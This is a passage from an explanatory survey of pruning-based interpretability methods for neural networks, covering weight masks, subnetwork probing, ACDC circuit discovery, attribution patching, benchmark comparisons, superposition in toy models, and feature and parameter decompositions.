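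In one experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. When an ordinary layered network kept only the weights selected for a + b, it got every a + b sum right but only 1% of the c + d sums, the rate expected from guessing among 100 answers. When the experimenters instead removed those weights and kept all the others, it got 94% of the c + d sums right and 20% of the a + b sums. The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. The masks locate these sets but don't show the steps by which either one adds.

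Masks also helped researchers study image classifiers. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on nine of ten categories of photographs, which removed the weights that served only the tenth. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing category and hardly changed on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to misclassify them as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

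A third result is harder to interpret. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, then trained a mask on examples that included "jump" alone but never combined with other words. The masked network did badly on the combinations, although the full one could do them. They concluded that the network had stored patterns for particular combinations instead of a general rule. The examples contained enough information to infer the rule, but that doesn't guarantee that a mask trained with the penalty will keep every weight that implements it. The mask may also drop parts of a general mechanism that its training examples never use.

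### Subnetwork probing

Researchers often test whether a language model represents some property of words, such as their part of speech, by training a small extra network, called a probe, to predict the property from the model's activations. A probe that succeeds may have learned the task itself rather than read the answer from the model. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead looked for a subnetwork of BERT that could do the task. They still trained a simple final layer to produce the labels, but they changed BERT only by removing weights.

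They used gates of the kind that Voita and colleagues had used on attention heads, and attached them to neurons in most experiments. For each gate, training adjusts a number θ. To set the gate for one run, the method draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes

S = σ((log(U/(1 − U)) + θ)/β)

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2S − 0.1))

where Z is the value of the gate and β controls how sharply it switches. The second line stretches S slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then cuts off the ends, so that Z can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. If β is 1 and θ is 0, S equals U. The gate is then fully closed when U is below 1/12, fully open when U is above 11/12, and partly open otherwise. Lowering θ to −5 closes it completely about 93% of the time.

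As in Voita and colleagues' method, training minimises the task error plus λ times the expected share of nonzero gates. Cao and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training, so that the gates could adjust to the task before the penalty took effect, and then raised it gradually. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which uses the same method, describes the last step, in which a threshold sets each gate to 0 or 1.

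Cao and colleagues compared the subnetworks with an ordinary probe on BERT and on two versions of it with random weights. One version kept BERT's word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, and the other kept none of its trained weights. A good method should score high on the trained model and low on the random ones.

| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Random layers, original embeddings | Everything random |
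|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech | Probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical relations | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Grammatical relations | Probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people and places | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names of people and places | Probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The subnetworks did clearly better than the probe on the trained model. The abstract says they did worse on random models, which would mean that they learn less by themselves, but the only large difference was for names when everything was random. For parts of speech, they did slightly better than the probe on both random models. A subnetwork of random layers could correctly label 87.5% of parts of speech, since the word alone is usually enough to identify its part of speech. So finding a subnetwork that does a task is weak evidence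 that the full model had learned it.

The subnetworks' locations are more informative. In trained BERT, the weights for parts of speech lay in the lowest layers, those for grammatical relations higher, and those for names higher still. Earlier research had found the same order by training a classifier on each layer. In the model with random layers, the weights for all three were spread evenly across the layers.

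### Pruning an image classifier down to one feature

A behaviour can also be the response of a single unit. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, took a filter in the middle of an image classifier and looked for the smallest part of the earlier layers that still produced the filter's activations. They ruled out fine-tuning because they wanted circuits that the network already contained.

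They removed kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one filter to another, because kernels correspond to the lines in a diagram of the circuit. Their most successful score for a kernel multiplies each activation it produces by the gradient of the target filter's response with respect to that activation, then averages the absolute values. This is the usual estimate of the effect of setting an activation to zero, applied to the filter's response instead of the network's error. In AlexNet and three other classifiers, gradient-based scores preserved the filters' responses better than magnitude pruning. The gradient measures a kernel's usefulness to the target filter, while the magnitude of its weights reflects its usefulness to every later filter.

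Hamblin and colleagues measured success by the correlation between a filter's activations before and after pruning, over 2,000 images. For some filters, the correlation was still high when only 0.1% of the relevant kernels remained, while others degraded quickly. They had used the same images to choose the kernels, so the circuits might do less well on new images.

One filter in AlexNet's third layer depended on 12,864 kernels. Hamblin and colleagues reduced these to 13 and drew the whole calculation, from the pixels to the filter. The heaviest connections showed that the filter mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre, although a standard picture of what activates it had suggested something much more complicated. This comes closer to the hope of 1988 than anything in the pruned ResNet-50, because a person can follow the whole calculation. But it explains only one filter, not how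 AlexNet classifies an image.

Hamblin and colleagues also pruned for particular images. One filter in the last convolutional layer of a specially trained AlexNet responded strongly both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. A circuit that preserved the response to terriers preserved the response to cylinders much less well, and vice versa. If the filter had been detecting something that the two have in common, each circuit should have preserved both responses. The two circuits used nearly the same kernels in the first layer and then diverged. As a control, the researchers divided the images into two random halves, each with both terriers and cylinders, and the circuits for the two halves were almost the same. The filter therefore combined two separate calculations.

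Another filter appeared to detect circles. A circuit pruned to preserve the filter's response to one arc still responded to larger and smaller arcs at the same orientation, but not to arcs at other orientations. Right-angled corners reduced the filter's activation, which would help it distinguish circles from squares. As with arcs, separate circuits responded to corners at different orientations.

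### ACDC, step by step

The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small had taken a great deal of manual work to find. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers. An edge connects each node to every later node that reads its output, including nodes several layers away, because they all share the residual stream. The procedure is as follows:

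1. Choose prompts that bring out the behaviour, such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15".
2. Choose corrupted prompts, which look similar but don't bring it out. For this task, they contain a starting year that gives the model no reason to avoid any two-digit ending.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store its activations.
4. Starting at the output, take each edge that leads into the node and replace the value it carries with the stored one. If the predictions hardly change, remove the edge for good.
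5. Move back to the next node and repeat until no nodes remain.

"Hardly change" has an exact meaning. If G is the full model and H is what remains of it so far, ACDC removes an edge when

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, averaged over the prompts, and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

Suppose heads A, B and C each have an edge to the output, and τ is 0.05. Suppose also that A and B perform the same function, so either is enough. ACDC tests C's edge first, then B's, then A's.

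| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to output | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Remove |
| B to output | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Remove |
| A to output | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.54 | Keep |

The final circuit contains only A. Its divergence of 0.06 is above τ because τ limits the increase from each removal, not the total. As with any two redundant heads, which one remains depends on the order in which they are tested.

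ACDC would next test the edges into the three heads. B and C no longer have a route to the output, so replacing their inputs would change nothing, and ACDC would remove those edges too.

### How well ACDC recovered known circuits

On the year-completion task, which Conmy and colleagues call Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had identified by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the hand-made circuit. That circuit has 262 edges in the version Conmy and colleagues used for comparison, so ACDC found about a quarter of them. The criterion in this run was how much more probability the model gives to endings above the starting year than to the others, so this run also didn't use the divergence.

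On the indirect-object task, one run of ACDC took eight minutes and kept nine heads, all from the known circuit of 26. These were enough to do the task, but they didn't include the negative heads, which lower the score of the correct name. ACDC found those only at a much lower threshold, when it kept 443 edges and included many heads that the original research had not mentioned. In a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, ACDC found a head that the first researchers to study the model by hand had left out of their main circuit and later added to improve its performance.

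In a broader test, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and measured how well ACDC separated the edges of hand-made circuits from other edges. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives about 0.5. They compared ACDC with adapted versions of two older methods, subnetwork probing and Michel and colleagues' head importance scores. The adapted probing method drops the trained final layer, and its gates blend original activations with corrupted ones instead of shrinking them to zero.

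| Task | Criterion | Removed edges carry | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | Divergence | Corrupted values | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | Divergence | Corrupted values | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Divergence | Zeros | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | Corrupted values | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
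| Indirect objects | Divergence | Corrupted values | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Indirect objects | Divergence | Zeros | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Indirect objects | Score difference | Corrupted values | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Reversing a list | Distance from correct list | Corrupted values | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Reversing a list | Distance from correct list | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

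ACDC came first on all three language tasks when it used the divergence and corrupted values, but last on two of them when it used the other criterion. The run that kept 68 edges used the criterion with which ACDC scored only 0.461 across all thresholds. Conmy and colleagues joined the results for different thresholds pessimistically, which lowers the scores somewhat, but the successful run clearly depended on a well-chosen threshold.

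The circuit for reversing a list is known for certain because a program compiled a known algorithm into the weights of a tiny transformer. This makes the task especially useful, since people found the other circuits by hand and may have missed edges or included too many. Using zeros as the replacement gave a perfect result on this task, while using corrupted values gave a very bad one. The opposite happened in GPT-2, so no single replacement was best everywhere.

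Conmy and colleagues also scrambled the weights of trained models to remove any mechanism, then checked whether the methods would find one anyway. The two older methods could still improve their criterion to some extent, particularly when they used zeros, which suggests that they are somewhat more likely to report circuits that don't exist.

They then built a small model in which either of two heads is enough to switch a unit on, like A and B above. ACDC and subnetwork probing each found one of the heads, but subnetwork probing also included several parts that do nothing. The importance scores found neither head. The order in which ACDC tested edges also affected its results in a real language model, on a separate task.

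### Faster scores and masks over edges

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, which took several hours in some of the larger searches. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It runs the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted one, then makes a single backward pass to compute gradients. The estimated effect of corrupting an edge is

(corrupted value − original value) · slope of the criterion with respect to that value

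*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this method to edges. A gradient measured at one point can still be misleading. Suppose a unit computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), where x and y are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The unit outputs 1 if either input is 1. When both are 1, a small change in either has no effect on the output, so both gradients are zero and the method would discard both edges.

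Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope along the path from the corrupted values to the original ones. If x and y rise together from 0 to 1, the output's slope with respect to each input is 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second. Each input therefore gets a score of 0.5, and both edges are kept. This takes several backward passes instead of one, but still far fewer than one run per edge.

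Researchers also began to learn masks over edges instead of nodes. Conmy and colleagues' version of subnetwork probing either removes a head or keeps it with all its connections to other surviving parts. They suggested that putting gates on edges might work better. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) developed such a method in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Training adjusts all the gates together, so the result doesn't depend on a testing order. The method can also keep a head while dropping most of its inputs. Two interchangeable heads remain a problem, because training can reduce the penalty on open gates by removing one of them.

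### Which methods lead now

Researchers had tested these methods on different tasks with different measures, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) set up a common benchmark. Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, answering simple multiple-choice questions and answering school science questions. Its models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, and part of the test data is secret.

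Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit by how far it restores the model's preference for the right answer:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the difference in score between the answer that is correct for the original prompt and the one that is correct for the corrupted prompt, and "nothing" means that every part carries its corrupted value. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for nothing and 2 for a circuit, f is 6/8, or 0.75. They compute f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line where f is 1.

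The CPR and CMD can give conflicting results. A circuit that leaves out heads that work against the right answer might have an m of 6, giving an f of 1.25. This raises the CPR but counts as an error of 0.25 in the CMD. Only the CMD measures faithfulness in the sense of how closely a circuit reproduces the original model's behaviour.

In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, attribution methods and learned masks did best at finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the benchmark later that year, in which the most effective approaches included averaging over several methods and filtering out parts whose contribution was unstable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces integrated gradients with RelP, which changes how gradients pass through certain steps in the model, and reports that RelP works well for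 edges between heads and MLP layers.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) is the most recent paper to claim first place. It reports that a method that learns its scores by training leads the public ranking with an average of 5.6. This figure appears to be a CPR, since a perfect CMD would be 0. If so, the average circuit separates the right answer from the wrong one more than five times as widely as the full model does. The method would then be very good at finding the parts that favour the right answer, but its circuits would not be faithful copies of the model.

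### What the corrupted prompts leave out

Fixed pairs of prompts make methods comparable, but the results still depend on which prompts are chosen. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt replaces one name in the indirect-object sentence with a random name, the circuit will contain what the model needs to prefer the correct name to a random one, but not everything it needs to produce the name.

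This kind of test misses parts that behave the same way on both prompts, because replacing their values changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had this problem when they studied the compiled transformers. Some parts depended only on the positions of items in the list, which were the same in every prompt, and ACDC could find them only after they also scrambled the position information.

The best defence of using corrupted prompts is that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Someone who asks why GPT-2 chose "Mary" over "John" may not need the parts that keep the sentence grammatical, and a corrupted prompt with different names leaves them out. Zero ablation would include many of those parts, and its result would also reflect any damage from the unnatural zeros. Two researchers who use different corrupted prompts can find different circuits without either being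 wrong, as long as each says which contrast the circuit explains. But presenting either circuit as the complete mechanism for the behaviour would be a mistake.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

A more serious objection is that even when researchers agree on the question and the criterion, these may not settle which circuit is the right one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. It was small enough that they could list every possible circuit, run each one as a separate network, and check whether it still gave all the right answers.

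Méloux and colleagues found 85 such circuits. For each one, they looked for ways to read the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total, most of which were incompatible with one another. Starting from an algorithm did not give a unique explanation either. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where the units' activations matched the algorithm's intermediate values. A match counted only if changing a value in the algorithm and in the network had the same effect on the output. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 different placements.

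As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone, with three units each, contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The search lists every circuit that gives the right answers, so it counts a circuit with one spare connection as a separate explanation. The test is also lenient, because it checks only the final answer, whereas ACDC compares all the predicted probabilities. But preferring the smallest circuit wouldn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one in their experiments, and they see no good reason to reject a completely different explanation because it needs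 one more unit.

They also found that networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because these networks had less capacity to spare. A language model has to do far more with its weights than a network that only learned XOR, so it may also have fewer explanations, but nobody has shown that it has only one. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears in large models needs to show why, and the backup heads in GPT-2 suggest that it doesn't disappear completely.

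Whether this matters depends on what the circuit is for. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model, and several explanations could do that equally well. Someone who wants to know how the model works needs stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states, including a causal reason for leaving out each excluded part. A circuit for XOR that works alone but ignores units the full network relies on would fail this test. Méloux and colleagues also suggest checking an explanation by several independent methods.

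### From a circuit to an explanation

Conmy and colleagues describe three stages in circuit research: choosing a behaviour, dividing the model into parts, and searching for the parts that produce it. ACDC automates the third stage, but a researcher still has to work out what the surviving parts do.

One example is a study of how GPT-2 Small chooses pronouns. Given "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", the model continues with "he". ACDC produced a circuit in which early layers process the name, two heads in the middle of the model carry information from the name to the word "is", and later heads carry it from there to the end of the sentence. Surprisingly, the model gathers the information at "is". The researchers then looked at the model without ablating anything and confirmed that the middle heads attend to the name and that two late heads attend to "is". Self-repair can't explain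 these attention patterns, because nothing had been removed.

The explanation is still incomplete. The node with the most incoming connections in the circuit is an MLP layer at the word "is", and the circuit doesn't show what that layer computes. A head can also be too large a unit. In the model that completes Python documentation, one head does two different jobs at different positions in the text. ACDC had treated that head as a single node, so the circuit it returned couldn't show that the head did two jobs.

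## Why deleting weights does not separate overlapping features, 2022–2026

Neurons pose the same problem as the head with two functions, but on a larger scale, since many respond to several unrelated things. Thrun had already objected that single hidden units often have no clear meaning. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to show when and why features share neurons.

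### Three features in two neurons

Their networks receive a list of feature values x, squeeze it into a smaller number of neurons h, and try to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W holds the values that one feature produces in the neurons, which define the feature's direction, and b is a bias. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of varying importance with two neurons. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored more features than it had neurons, which is called superposition. It stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

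For three equally important and equally rare features, the best layout in two neurons is an equilateral triangle. The first feature can lie at (1, 0), the second at (−½, √3/2) and the third at (−½, −√3/2), where √3/2 is about 0.87. The neurons in this model can be negative because only the output sets negative values to zero.

Suppose the bias is zero and only the second feature is on, with a value of 1. The neurons then hold (−½, 0.87). Taking the dot product with each feature's direction gives −½, 1 and −½, and the output step sets the negative numbers to zero. The result is 0, 1, 0, which matches the input. The network also recovers either of the other features exactly when it is on alone. When the first two are on together, the output is ½, ½, 0 instead of 1, 1, 0. When all three are on, their directions cancel and all three outputs are zero.

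The error from sharing neurons depends on how often features are active together. Suppose a network has two neurons for three features, and each feature is either 0 or 1, independently of the others. Instead of sharing neurons among all three, the network could give two features a neuron each and always output the average for the third.

| How often each feature is on | Average squared error with two separate neurons | Average squared error with the triangle |
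|---|---|---|
| 5% of inputs | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| 50% of inputs | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The triangle is much better at 5%, where two or more features coincide on only 0.7% of inputs, but worse at 50%, where they coincide on half. This result depends on the output function, which discards the −½ that each feature causes in the other two. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains from storing more features than it has neurons.

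### What a deletion removes

The next table shows the output for each feature after someone deletes one of the two neurons.

| Feature that is on | Output of the full network | Without the second neuron | Without the first neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Second | 0, 1, 0 | 0, ¼, ¼ | 0, ¾, 0 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1 | 0, ¼, ¼ | 0, 0, ¾ |

Deleting the second neuron leaves the first feature intact but makes the other two indistinguishable, because both are represented as −½ in the remaining neuron. No later layer can recover the difference. Deleting the first neuron removes only the first feature, though it weakens the other two by a quarter. This is possible only because the first feature lies exactly along that neuron. Neither deletion removes only the second feature or keeps only the second feature.

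Cutting single weights doesn't help much either. In this small model, someone could cut the two weights that lead from the second feature, because the input has a separate entry for every feature. A layer in the middle of a real network generally has no such list. Suppose the triangle feeds another pair of neurons with the same layout, through weights that pass both values on unchanged:

[[1, 0], [0, 1]]

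Only two of these weights aren't already zero, and deleting one has the same effect as deleting a neuron. To remove just the second feature and keep the other two at three quarters of their strength, one would have to change the weights to

[[0.75, 0.43], [0.43, 0.25]]

This changes all four weights and sets none of them to zero, so no pruning method could arrive at it.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the same problem through the connections between features in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In the triangle, each feature connects to itself with a weight of 1 and to each of the others with a weight of −½. The −½ weights are interference weights, which exist only because the features share neurons. A size threshold would separate the real weights from the interference weights in this example. But in a one-layer language model that the AI company Anthropic had studied earlier,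 the real and interference weights of a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) overlapped in size. Magnitude pruning would therefore delete some real connections and keep some interference, even if it were applied to features instead of neurons.

A more reliable test is to delete each connection and measure how much worse the network gets. With 10 million features, that would mean testing 100 trillion connections. Olah and colleagues tried several scores that require less computation on toy models, and found them more promising when losing an important connection counted for more than losing a trivial one. They describe their note as very preliminary, but think interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model.

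### The objection to pruning dense networks

Superposition gives a reason to expect pruning to fail as a way of understanding an ordinary, dense network. The argument has five steps:

1. The network represents more features than it has neurons.
2. Features therefore share neurons, and connections between features share weights.
3. Pruning can only delete neurons, weights or other built-in parts.
4. Most deletions therefore affect several features, and the surviving parts still have several meanings.
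5. A person can't understand a network whose parts have several meanings.

The best-supported step in the argument is that a network with many features must share neurons among them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that this follows from counting alone, since there aren't enough neurons to give every feature its own. Experiments with toy models confirm that training can produce such sharing.

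It is harder to establish whether large networks have more features than neurons, because nobody has a list of their features to count. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what their results implied for real networks. Their working definition of a feature was any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admitted that this is slightly circular. The evidence from real networks is mostly indirect. Superposition would produce filters like the one in AlexNet that responded to both terriers and metal cylinders, and it's hard to see why a network with spare neurons would combine the two.

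There is also good evidence that some neurons and weights have clear meanings. The toy models formed both dedicated and shared neurons, and many neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 detect recognisable things such as curves. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that networks may reserve neurons for their most important or frequent features and have the rest share neurons. Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of AlexNet's units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves, so the units were not arbitrary. Hamblin and colleagues' 13 kernels, which detect a magenta dot, show that weights can also have a clear meaning. The objection that features overlap is probably stronger for large language models, where Elhage and colleagues thought neurons with a single clear meaning were rare. Even there it is disputed, as the title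 of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* indicates.

Whether a deletion mixes features up also depends on which inputs matter. If a task never involves the first feature of the triangle, the second neuron is enough to tell the other two apart, because it holds 0.87 for one and −0.87 for the other. Deleting the first neuron could then leave a correct, smaller circuit for that task. Training tends to make this possible. Elhage and colleagues gave a network ten neurons to store two sets of ten features, where features in the same set always occurred together. The network placed the features within each set nearly at right angles, so they hardly interfered with one another. This may be why pruning for a single behaviour works as well as it does in networks with superposition. Whole-network pruning can't use this arrangement, because it has to preserve both sets.

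Parts with several meanings make a network harder to understand, but not always impossible to understand. Lu and colleagues extracted clear rules even though hidden unit H1 had no everyday meaning, because they could list every combination of the units' values. Nobody can do that for thousands of neurons. So the argument doesn't rule out pruning dense networks in general, but it gives good reason to doubt that pruning a whole language model will make it readable.

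### Turning activations into features

If built-in parts are the problem, one solution is to find better parts before pruning. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately and to use few directions at a time. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one feature.

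For the triangle, an autoencoder could have three units, one for each feature's direction. Removing the second unit would remove the second feature and leave the other two at full strength, which no deletion of neurons could do. But the reconstruction is imperfect when the first two features are on together. The neurons then hold (0.5, 0.87). If the autoencoder reads features the way the toy network's output does, its units for those features would each have a value of ½, and it would reconstruct (0.25, 0.43), half the original activation.

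A transcoder learns to imitate a computation instead of a set of activations. It uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so researchers don't have to trace a feature through the layer's original neurons. Features in a cross-layer transcoder read from one layer and can write to several later ones.

Researchers can then prune a graph of features much as they would a graph of heads. They score each feature by its effect on the behaviour, keep the highest-scoring ones, and hold the others at a reference value. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built graphs from the features of sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. People can use these graphs to intervene on a model and edit it, as Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. The models in this work included Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, according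 to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which use cross-layer transcoders to explain a model's output on a single prompt. Olah and colleagues write that the main motivation was to avoid interference weights. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, so most of the interference between them has no effect and the graph can leave it out. But a graph for one prompt doesn't show how the model behaves on others. By July 2025, Anthropic was training cross-layer transcoders with tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worried that they would eventually need billions.

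### How much a small feature graph keeps

With so many features, it's expensive even to have a language model write a description of each one. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, therefore prune before they interpret. They apply attribution patching to features, and score feature f at position t by

score = Σₛ (change in activation × what f writes to s) · slope of the criterion at s

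where s stands for each later place that the feature writes to. They keep the K highest-scoring occurrences on each prompt, counting a feature again each time it appears at a different position.

A second version also tests features that score just below the cutoff. It measures how much each one contributes together with a feature already selected, beyond what the two contribute separately. In Llama-3.2-1B, a feature that responds to words starting with "J" scored too low to be kept on its own, but the second version kept it because it strengthened the effect of a later feature that detects given names.

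The table shows this version's results on the indirect-object task. Faithfulness is again the share of the full model's preference for the correct name that the circuit restores. Divergence measures how much the pruned replacement differs from the original model.

| Occurrences kept per prompt | Llama-3.2-1B: faithfulness | Llama-3.2-1B: divergence | Gemma-2-2B: faithfulness | Gemma-2-2B: divergence |
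|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 1.22 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The scores clearly identify useful features. With 100 features, Chen and colleagues reached a divergence that would take about 4,000 features chosen at random from those active on a prompt. But even 200 occurrences restored only about half of the preference, and the researchers consider circuits of 400 or more too large for people to understand. Faithfulness on Gemma also varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

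Larger circuits were also harder to read because their features were less clear on average. To measure clarity, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to write text that would activate a feature, using only the feature's description. When Llama completed Python documentation, average clarity fell from 0.765 with 50 occurrences to 0.637 with 100. A reader who wants a more faithful graph therefore has to study more features, including less clear ones.

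Using features didn't eliminate redundancy either. When Chen and colleagues tested features by removing them one at a time, as ACDC does with edges, an average of only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect. They attribute this to redundant features and to features that compensate for the one removed. Past about 200 features, choosing by this test was no better than choosing at random.

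### Splitting the weights instead

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced another approach, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which learns to split a network's weights into components. Each component is a complete set of weights for the network, and training makes the components add up to the original weights. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter, switches off all but the top k, and runs the network again. Training also makes this second run match the original output, and a further penalty favours simple components.

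A component removed for one input may be essential for another, so the method deletes nothing permanently, whereas ordinary pruning has to choose one set of weights for all inputs. However, each of the method's components takes as much memory as the whole network. The method also found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings, including k, and worked only on toy models.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller. They write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For every piece, a small extra network looks at the input and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

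m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1, so the network's output has to survive losing any amount of that piece. Training matches the original output under these random cuts and pushes every g towards zero.

Random cuts test many combinations of pieces, which makes redundancy harder to miss. If either of two pieces is enough on its own, g can't be zero for both, because some random draws would remove most of both. Either one could still end up as the important piece after training. The method recovered the known mechanisms of five toy models, two of which had been too difficult for the earlier method.

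Random draws can also miss the combination that does the most damage. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful combinations during training and required the output to be preserved under those as well. They decomposed a whole four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The pieces they found in its attention layers typically spanned several heads, so a search that keeps or removes whole heads would split them. To test their understanding, they edited by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

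All these methods assume that a network's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms, but Olah and colleagues doubt this. Suppose two features share one neuron, one positive and one negative, and the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this. If each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the weights would add up to 4 instead of 2. One could call the shared weight a single mechanism, but this becomes less natural when features share only part of a weight.

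### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan and colleagues borrowed a technique from compression that replaces a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

This creates a new layer of units between the input and the output. Each unit connects only to the inputs with nonzero entries in its column of A and the outputs with nonzero entries in its row of B. Fitting A and B already removes many connections. To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues then score the units on a task, keep the best ones and hold the rest at their average activation.

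Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix with sparsely connected units in each of GPT-2 Small, three Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2, a few thousand tokens of text were enough for a close fit, compared with about a million for transcoders and other trained replacements. Circuits made from the new units also needed fewer connections to do the same tasks. That measure favours this method, which limits the number of connections, over the others, which don't. But when Yan and colleagues factorised the GPT-2 matrix exactly, without sparsity, the resulting circuits also needed more connections than the sparse ones, so the advantage comes from sparse connections and not just from the added layer of units.

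Sparse connections don't give the units clear meanings, because the units still take input from ordinary neurons, which may be shared between features. Yan and colleagues warn against treating each unit as independent or as having a single meaning. They inspected six high-scoring units for the year-completion task and found that four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

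Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small was harder, because the errors added up. The resulting model's prediction loss was 3.90, and fell to 3.44 after further training of the nonzero entries. Yan and colleagues trained a model of similar sparsity from scratch on about 140 times as much text, and its loss was about the same, at 3.45. Since both models are sparse, comparing them doesn't show how closely the replacement follows GPT-2. The further training also brings back the old problem with fine-tuning.

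### The cost of a replacement

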